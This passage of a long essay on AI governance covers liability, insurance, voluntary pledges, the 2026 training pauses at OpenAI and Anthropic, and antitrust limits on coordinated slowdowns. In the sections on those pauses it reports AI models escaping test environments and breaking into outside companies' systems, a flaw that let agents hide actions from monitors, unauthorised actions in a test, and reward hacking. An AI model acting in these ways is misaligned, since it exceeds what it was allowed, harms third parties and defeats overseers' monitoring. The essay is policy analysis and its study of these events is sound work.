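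But the company may not have enough money to pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) finds that people and firms in this position take too little care to prevent harm, because they would pay for only part of it. The release example is an extreme case, in which the company could pay for only a twentieth of the harm.

A company's incentive to prevent accidents also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, it pays for an accident however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a safety measure costs $4 billion and halves the chance of a $1 trillion accident, from 1% to 0.5%. The measure prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a company worth $600 billion can pay no more than that in damages. Under strict liability, the measure saves the company 0.5% of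 $600 billion, or $3 billion, so it skips the measure. Under negligence, taking the measure frees it from liability, which saves it 1% of $600 billion, or $6 billion, so it takes the measure. A company worth less than $400 billion would skip it under either rule.

Weil nevertheless wants strict liability for AI. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a tiger, activities for which the law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. He argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that victims would struggle to prove negligence. They would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and current US law does not count "don't build it" as one. The negligence rule worked in the $600 billion example only because the court knew exactly which measure the company should have taken. With a new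 kind of AI system, perhaps only the company would know that.

Strict liability still doesn't solve the problem of harms too large for anyone to pay for. For these, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. If an AI system caused a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the company would pay for both the damage it did and the catastrophe it risked.

In the release example, the expected harm was $20 billion and the company's own expected loss was $1 billion, which leaves $19 billion of expected harm that the company doesn't pay for. Suppose the early release also carries a 10% chance of a related accident that does $1 billion of damage. If the court adds $190 billion in punitive damages whenever that accident happens, the company expects to pay another $19 billion, which makes early release a bad deal, so it waits.

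But suppose the chance of the small accident is only 1%. The punitive damages would have to be $1.9 trillion, which is more than the company is worth, so the company again couldn't pay in full. Weil concedes in the comments on his post that his scheme would work poorly in worlds where warning shots are rare. Some of the worst dangers may come with few warning shots. For example, an AI system that hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped would cause few small accidents first.

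A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only where the best ways to prevent the small accidents would also reduce the large risk. That limit is sensible but hard for a court to apply, because the court would have to decide how two very different accidents are related when one of them has never happened.

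US law also doesn't currently support any of this. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't occur. He thinks change is more likely to come through legislation. But legislators could also reduce liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from claims over customers' misuse if private bodies certify the developers. Weil still supports his own plan. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he gave that February describes liability as the central pillar of AI governance.

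### What insurance can add

Weil would also require AI developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A company pays premiums every year, whether or not it has an accident, so if its insurer can see how careful it is and charges accordingly, the company saves money by being careful now. Shavell (2005) examined compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements as remedies for individuals who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, and expected many, though not all, of his conclusions to hold for firms. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the damage, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

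Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay. Insurers counter this by inspecting customers, refusing bad risks and making customers pay part of each loss. US car insurers also jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. But Trout also cites insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to treat requirements as a formality and hide information.

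The biggest obstacle with AI is the size of the possible losses. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance cover. In 2025 he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay for a loss of that size, while many start-ups would go bankrupt, though he warned that the start-ups' finances were volatile. He was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the main distortion in the industry, and he put more weight on the race for market share and on overconfidence. His conclusion seems right for a $20 billion accident but doesn't extend to a $20 trillion one, which no AI company could pay for. All US property and casualty insurers together have spare capital of about $1.1 trillion.

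If the company in the release example bought $20 billion of extra cover, the insurer would expect to pay out 0.1% of that, or $20 million. A premium of about that much is tiny compared with the $6 billion from an early release. The insurer might insist on more tests before agreeing to the policy, which would help more than the premium. But the insurer, like the company, would have much less reason for caution than the public, because it would have only $20 billion at stake.

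US nuclear law provides one way to raise the limit. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared second layer. The law caps the industry's total liability. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar system for AI, in which the developer alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, up to a cap, whether or not it was at fault. Making one party liable simplifies lawsuits, and a cap makes insurers more willing to offer cover.

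A company worth $50 billion can pay victims only $50 billion, even if its liability is unlimited. A liability cap set well above what the company could pay alone, combined with compulsory insurance, can therefore protect victims better. The cap also benefits the industry, because companies don't have to pay for damage above the limit. Sharing the insurance gives each company a reason to care how its competitors behave, since it may have to help pay for their accidents. But the pooled money would still be small compared with the worst harms. If ten AI developers each put in $20 billion, their pool would cover 1% of the damage in the release example.

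Without a mandate, insurers have been moving away from these risks. Trout found in 2025 that ordinary business policies probably covered most of the AI losses seen so far, such as bad advice or copied material, but that very few mentioned AI. More insurers were excluding it, and late that year Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US policies, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Liability insurance is also of little use against deliberate attacks, since criminals can't insure themselves against harm they intend to cause. Trout would prefer a specialised insurer that covers only catastrophes, ideally owned by the developers it insures, and expects this would need a government mandate. His employer sells AI insurance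 but did not fund the research.

Hadfield and Freedman go further and say that insurers cannot price AI risk until government sets clear liability standards. This is mostly right for catastrophes but too strong as a general claim. They acknowledge that ordinary tort law already applies to AI developers, and insurers were covering small AI losses under it. A business can also insure its own property against damage without any liability law, although this protects the victim and the developer pays nothing. A developer that expects to go bankrupt before paying all the damages from a catastrophe has little reason to buy cover for the part it could not pay, so legislators would have to make it liable and require it to insure.

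The remaining objection is that nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil would collect the money beforehand, through punitive damages for smaller accidents. This is a good answer if smaller accidents happen long enough before the catastrophe. One commenter on his post worried that an AI developer might gain control of the future before a court could settle such a complicated case. Compulsory insurance would take effect sooner, because a developer would need a policy before training or releasing a dangerous system. But insurers won't charge for claims that nobody would be alive to make, so the premium would reflect only the accidents that people survive. Trout thinks that work to prevent those accidents would also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that they share causes.

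He has also proposed that government charge developers for the risks that private insurers cannot cover and spend the money on safety. He acknowledges that for extinction the charge would be a tax, since nobody would be left to compensate. Companies would at least pay it before any harm occurred. To set the rate, officials would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and experts disagree widely about that.

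## What AI companies have done when safety was costly

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight promises about safety, and Apple joined them in 2024. The promises included testing their models for dangers, sharing what they found, guarding their model weights and reporting publicly on what their systems could and couldn't do. Nobody could fine a company for breaking its word, and no official had the job of checking. The promises were therefore an early test of what companies do for the public when nobody forces them to, though an easy one, since many of them took little effort to keep.

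### The 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 16 out of 30, with OpenAI highest at 25 and Apple lowest at 4.

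A "no" meant that the researchers had found no public evidence, not that the company had broken its promise. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, so a company could do excellent work without publicizing it and score badly. The scores are also out of date, because they describe the models and practices of 2024.

Companies did best where keeping a promise also helped sell the product. All 16 described what their models could do, which also served as advertising. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

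Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores, since eleven companies scored zero and the best three got two questions out of three. The next lowest average, 34.4%, was for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards. Some of the low security scores have an innocent explanation, because several signatories build few models of their own and publishing security arrangements may help thieves.

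The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already fit how the first group did business. If so, the companies that kept their promises best may be the ones that had to change least. The study also can't show what any of the companies would have done without promising.

### A promise to pause, and its withdrawal

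Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made a more expensive promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to how dangerous its models become. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Keeping that promise could have halted the work that most of its future income depends on.

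Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. According to Anthropic's policy page, the new version relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, which the company writes itself.

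In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can be only as careful as its lead allows, and Anthropic's new policy adopts much the same rule. This is a reasonable position, since a company that stops alone may only delay the danger. But every company in a race can make that argument, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant, so the new policy is harder for outsiders to enforce than the old promise was.

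On this evidence, the LessWrong commenter looks right, or nearly right, about companies. A promise that cost little survived in part, and Anthropic withdrew a costly one before it had to stop. Events later in 2026 complicate this conclusion.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled environment during a test of their hacking skills. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and of four other services that OpenAI didn't name, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. The models seem to have been trying to complete the test rather than pursuing a goal of their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Even so, they did damage to companies that had no part in the test, without anyone telling them to. One of the models was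 a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI (2026) says it has deactivated it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: the July incident, and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls.

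OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor other training and testing in which models used tools.

OpenAI also followed a safety rule to its own disadvantage when it slowed Astra's development. Axios reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results itself. On 1 September, while it was revising the framework, it announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level, and in the same post it judged its safeguards good enough for release.

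CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its understanding of the July incident, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour. Those inquiries dealt with the break-in, so the public has to trust OpenAI that training stopped for two weeks and that the exceptions were as small as it says.

The next pause came weeks later, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the pause lasted 11 days and that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet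 through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

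During the September pause, OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had planned to release it in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale for professional use on 17 November, according to the Brazilian report *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026). Customers therefore waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra.

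A cancelled release is much easier to check than a pause in training, because anyone can see that the product isn't for sale. But nobody outside the company could confirm the reason, and companies also delay products that don't work well.

Since then OpenAI has added more stages at which it can stop a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it reaches customers. An internal group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. A board that takes this oversight seriously could stop a launch that managers wanted, but it is still part of the same organisation.

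### Anthropic's stoppages and its delayed model

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suggested it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped some of its own training for several weeks.

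On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into the real computer systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests, because a test environment run by another company was mistakenly connected to the internet. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests.

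Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests too. It also stopped training those models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks that models practise on to earn rewards. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, though some environments still needed a manual check or better monitoring. Anthropic planned an independent review of the incidents with METR, but the length and extent of the stoppage are known only from the company's own account, as in OpenAI's case.

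The same post describes costly decisions Anthropic made before the July incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the environments in use. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

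These are substantial setbacks for a company whose competitors kept releasing products. But the post also explains that the freeze was necessary because Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than it could check them. Some of its reviewers had also dismissed genuine warnings from the automated checks as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, of six weeks. The company would begin pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of developing its next leading model, in January rather than November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident had prompted the decision, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety and security projects. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American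 companies are often only a few months apart.

Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* goes further than other reports and says that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. But it also says that the company has continued to release new models in recent months, so the delay in training is the more reliable example.

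A lead of a few months may not be "significant" under the February policy. If it isn't, Anthropic has done more than its own rules required, nine months after weakening them because it didn't want to be bound. Outsiders still can't rely on the company to act this way, because it was free to decide otherwise.

Neither company has stopped altogether. Amodei considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). In November, employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. Exame's report on those interviews found no decision by either company to hold back a whole generation of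 models.

### Why they paused

The pauses show that profit-seeking companies will sometimes do something costly for safety, but they don't show that the companies acted for the public's sake. Managers may have worried about other people, feared lawsuits and new laws, or wanted to protect their companies' networks and secrets. What we should expect from companies in the future depends on which of these motives led to the pauses.

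| Explanation | When the company would act | Whom it would protect | When it would restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | On learning of a danger, even if nobody else knew | Anyone at risk | When the danger to others had fallen |
| Fear of lawsuits or laws | When victims or politicians noticed, or soon might | People who could sue or complain | When the legal or political risk had fallen |
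| Protecting its own systems | When its network, models or secrets were at risk | Itself | When it had repaired its own defences |

The companies' interest in protecting themselves explains much of what they did. Anthropic says it began its security drive in April because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it had a model that well-resourced attackers might want to steal. It is also using its November delay to better protect its model weights and the algorithms behind them, which are trade secrets. OpenAI restarted training in October once it had repaired its own research systems, as one would expect of a company protecting itself.

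But self-protection can't explain everything the companies did. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the July incidents, which happened in another company's test environment. When it stopped those tests and asked outside testers to adopt stricter practices, it was mainly protecting strangers. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. In the company's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work. Protecting its own network doesn't easily explain why it would inconvenience paying customers to protect hospitals and banks that may not be customers.

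But fear of the law could explain it. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim that could hire lawyers, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. An article that the Office of Rep. Lieu republished in August discusses both a proposed AI Kill Switch Act and calls in Congress for action after the incidents. OpenAI told the White House about its plan to delay GPT-6.1 Astra without being asked to, and it announced the delay the day before AI executives met President Trump.

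A pause soon after an accident is only weak evidence that a company was responding to politicians, because an accident that attracts their attention also gives a well-meaning company reason to think something is wrong. Anthropic described its April freeze in detail only at the end of August, which suggests that it wasn't trying to impress legislators in April. It might still have wanted to prevent an accident for which someone could sue.

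Amodei has also asked for a law that would let regulators block the training of dangerous models, including those of his own company, Anthropic. His proposal went well beyond the voluntary accord that Anthropic and other companies had signed with the White House in September. The request seems odd for someone who simply fears regulation, though a company could still prefer a law that also slows its competitors, or hope to get a milder law by asking early.

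Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence of concern for others. No accident had forced it, and OpenAI had released a new Astra two weeks before. Anthropic had also just raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, so new shareholders would bear some of the cost. The evidence is still ambiguous, since the delay also protects trade secrets. The February decision to throw away three days of training is weaker evidence, because a model that cheats at its tasks is also a worse product.

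The motives are hard to separate mainly because they favored the same actions. When a model escapes from a company's test environment and breaks into someone else's computers, fixing the problem protects outsiders, but it also protects the company from embarrassment, lawsuits and perhaps theft. A better test would be a danger that fell almost entirely on outsiders, that no journalist or legislator had heard of, and that a company could remove only by letting a competitor overtake it. No pause in 2026 met all those conditions. The pauses lasted two weeks, 11 days and six weeks, which is short compared with a lead of several months. In the summer, both companies slowed down at around the same time, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by slowing down alone.

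The commenter's argument depends less on a company's motive than on when it acts. To the extent that fear of lawsuits or regulation caused the pauses, the state was already protecting the public without issuing an order. A company doesn't need the state to make it protect itself, but doing so protects the public only from risks the company also faces.

The timing is less reassuring, because both companies spent heavily only after their models had broken into other people's systems. Before July, neither had checks in place that would have caught the break-ins as they happened. OpenAI had not monitored all the relevant work, and Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of its evaluations after the fact. Reacting afterward may be enough for accidents of this size, from which the victims can recover, but not for a catastrophe that came without a smaller accident first.

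A company can want to protect the public, be willing to pay for it, and still release a dangerous model because the model passed its tests. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic says that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has added tests for that behaviour, but says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult.

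## Whether AI companies can police one another

AI companies might protect the public without waiting for a better state if they could jointly arrange slowdowns like those of the summer of 2026 and hold one another to them. The LessWrong commenter left this possibility out, but people who share a commons have often governed it together.

### How a Swiss village kept its pasture

Hardin's herdsmen ruin their pasture because anyone may use it and no rule limits the number of animals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom showed that many real commons aren't like that. She studied pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had made their own rules, and some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that Hardin wrongly treated a free-for-all as the only form of shared ownership.

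One of Ostrom's cases is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps whose people grazed their cows on shared mountain meadows. In 1483 the villagers founded an association to manage the land, and they barred outsiders who bought property in the village from using it. Under a rule from 1517, each villager could send up only as many cows as his hay could feed through the winter, so nobody could simply add another animal as Hardin's herdsman does. A village official fined people who sent too many cows and kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to look for violations. The villagers also counted every family's cows when they reached the meadows, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on the number.

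Ostrom found eight features that lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tended to have and failed ones tended to lack. Garrido-Merchán uses these features to classify ways of sharing the data, computing power and models that go into AI. Public safety is a different commons, and the few companies that train the most capable models meet only some of the conditions for governing it.

| Principle | What it means | Frontier developers in 2026 |
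|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the group shares and who belongs to it | Partly met: the leaders know one another, but newcomers and foreign rivals can stay outside |
| Rules that fit local conditions | What members may take suits the resource and matches what they contribute | Not met: the companies have no agreed measure of how much caution each one owes |
| Collective choice | Most people who live under the rules can help to change them | Met for the companies but not for the public |
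| Monitoring | The monitors are members or answer to the members | Beginning, as some companies let outside evaluators in |
| Graduated penalties | A small penalty for a minor offence, a larger one for a serious offence | Not met |
| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Not met: the companies have no shared tribunal |
| Right to organise | The government does not challenge the members' right to make rules | In dispute, because of antitrust law |
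| Nested layers | In a large system, small groups work inside bigger ones | Barely met: US and Chinese developers have no common body |

Half a dozen companies should find it easier to strike a bargain than Ostrom's communities did, which ranged from about 50 people to 15,000. But Ostrom's villagers and fishermen made rules for a resource they themselves lived on, while a bargain among developers would leave out most of the people at risk. Garrido-Merchán thinks collective choice most sharply separates a commons from a company or a regulator, and an agreement among a few developers about everyone's safety mostly lacks it.

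Monitoring is also harder than in Törbel, where neighbours can count the cows on a hillside. Nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether the machines inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A company can see when a competitor releases a product, but by then it is often too late.

The lack of penalties may be the biggest gap. In the earlier example of ten imaginary companies, one that skips the safety measure while the other nine adopt it gains 18 instead of 15. A fine of more than 3 would remove that incentive if the others always noticed, but the fine would have to be more than 12 if they noticed only one time in four.

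Expelling the cheat wouldn't work, because the nine careful companies can't keep it from enjoying the public trust that their care protects. It would still get the same 18 it got by cheating. Törbel, by contrast, could keep a man's cows off the meadow. An industry that wants to police itself therefore needs something it can withhold, such as insurance or useful information, or else an outsider who can punish.

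### Nuclear power, chemicals and DNA

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, US nuclear power companies feared that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people to each plant, including staff on loan from other companies. The reviewers spend about two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and comparing what they find with INPO's standards. They then rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives have learned one another's results at a private annual meeting. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how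 strongly this embarrassed the executives whose plants did badly.

Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years, but the plant did not change enough. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and by the end of 1988 the two most senior executives had left. INPO had made similar criticisms before, but they carried far more weight once the NRC had closed the plant.

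Nuclear operators also have financial reasons to take INPO seriously. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, and shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act gives every operator a reason to press other companies about the safety of their reactors.

The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO was only part of the reason, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities earn more when their reactors keep running. Utilities could also share safety methods more easily than AI companies can, because most were regional monopolies in the 1980s and didn't risk losing customers to one another.

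The chemical industry's programme had much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1988 the main US chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. They reported on their own progress, and the association had no explicit penalties for members that made none.

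Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used US government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members did not clean up faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that members cleaned up more slowly.

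One explanation is that dirty companies joined to benefit from the reputation of clean ones. That doesn't always happen with voluntary promises, since the earliest signatories of the 2023 White House pledges on AI scored better than the later ones. The study also measured only pollution, so Responsible Care may have done more for plant safety or transport. But a 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger supported the result on pollution. Using data on releases between 1988 and 2001, it found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The trade association later began to require certification by outsiders, which suggests that it no longer thought self-reporting was enough.

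Companies that make DNA to order are more like AI companies, because a customer could use their product as a weapon. In 2009 a group of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen both orders and customers. Leung cited this voluntary screening. When researchers later tested suppliers with disguised orders, most filled them.

Screening is only about as effective as the least careful supplier, since someone with bad intentions needs just one who will sell to them. It also costs money and annoys honest customers, so a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster. The consortium has no power over suppliers outside it. Similarly, if one frontier AI developer refuses to help hackers, they can turn to any other developer that will.

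Three industries are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in many other ways. Still, the one with the best record had a regulator that could close a plant, and neither of the others had a comparable regulator. AI companies would be trying to police one another without one while competing much harder than the utilities did.

### What AI companies have tried

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum supports safety research and works out common practices. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and dangerous capabilities. Because that information is valuable, the Forum could in principle punish a company that behaved badly by withholding it. But withholding a warning about a new kind of attack would endanger that company's customers, and punishing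 members isn't one of the Forum's stated purposes. Elon Musk's AI company, known as xAI or SpaceXAI, was not one of those six members.

Common practices can do a lot of good even without penalties. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for governing AI through voluntary private standards written by committees of companies, academics and others. They argue that such standards draw on the people who know the technology best, change faster than laws and cross borders easily. They concede that the standards aren't binding and that industry may capture the committees, but think it is a mistake to compare a real arrangement with a perfect one. The commenter replied similarly to complaints about regulatory capture.

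Supporters of private standards draw their main evidence from the internet, mobile networks and computer security. Much of it concerns standards that nobody wants to break. A company whose phones can't connect to the network has no customers, so it follows the standard out of self-interest. A rule against releasing profitable but dangerous models is different, because a company gains by breaking it while others keep it. Private standards therefore look promising for working out how to test a model, but much less so for making a company act on a bad result.

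An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, deals with that second problem. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model failed, its developer would stop certain work and tell the others, which would stop related work too. They would restart only once they had suitable precautions. The proposal has four versions:

1. Developers pause voluntarily, under pressure from the public.
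2. Developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions.
3. One auditor tests several developers' models, and they have all agreed to pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Each successive version makes it harder for one company to carry on while the others wait, but also depends more on someone outside the companies. Only the last gives anyone the power to compel a developer that has made no agreement.

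In July 2026 the leading AI companies came close to asking for something like the second version when they signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the companies' admission in the letter of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which is the problem described in the race models.

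Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI was improving faster than companies could make it safe, partly because AI had begun to help build its successors. He asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Under his plan, governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

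Amodei put the evaluators first because without them no company could check whether another was keeping to a limit. He also wanted laws, but said they would take time. In the meantime, he said, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Such agreement among competitors is striking, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man had endorsed the full plan. Each company can let in evaluators on its own, but a limit on the pace of development would require all of them to agree, and that agreement may be illegal.

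### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, such as fixing prices or limiting output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down AI development as a deal to restrict output or innovation. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) raised the same problem in June, before Amodei's essay but after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

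Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that competitors could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

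Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Those companies were holding back a technology that protected the public, whereas Amodei wants to hold back one that may endanger it. But in both kinds of deal, competitors promise not to outdo one another, and an official may find it hard to tell them apart. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that American specialists in competition law worried that the AI slowdown might be an illegal deal of this sort.

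Within ten days of Amodei's essay, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies coordinated to slow development and that subscribers could get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but Tom's Hardware quotes their objection that Amodei's plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lawyer fears that AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-making companies control safety.

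Suppose that 100 million people subscribe and that an agreed slowdown makes each subscription worth $1 less a month. Subscribers would lose $1.2 billion a year, and because US antitrust law triples damages, the companies would owe $3.6 billion for every year of the agreement. The plaintiffs would first have to prove that an agreement existed. A company may lawfully slow down on its own, even because it sees a competitor doing so. The summer's pauses are therefore fairly safe legally, but each company has to guess what the other will do next.

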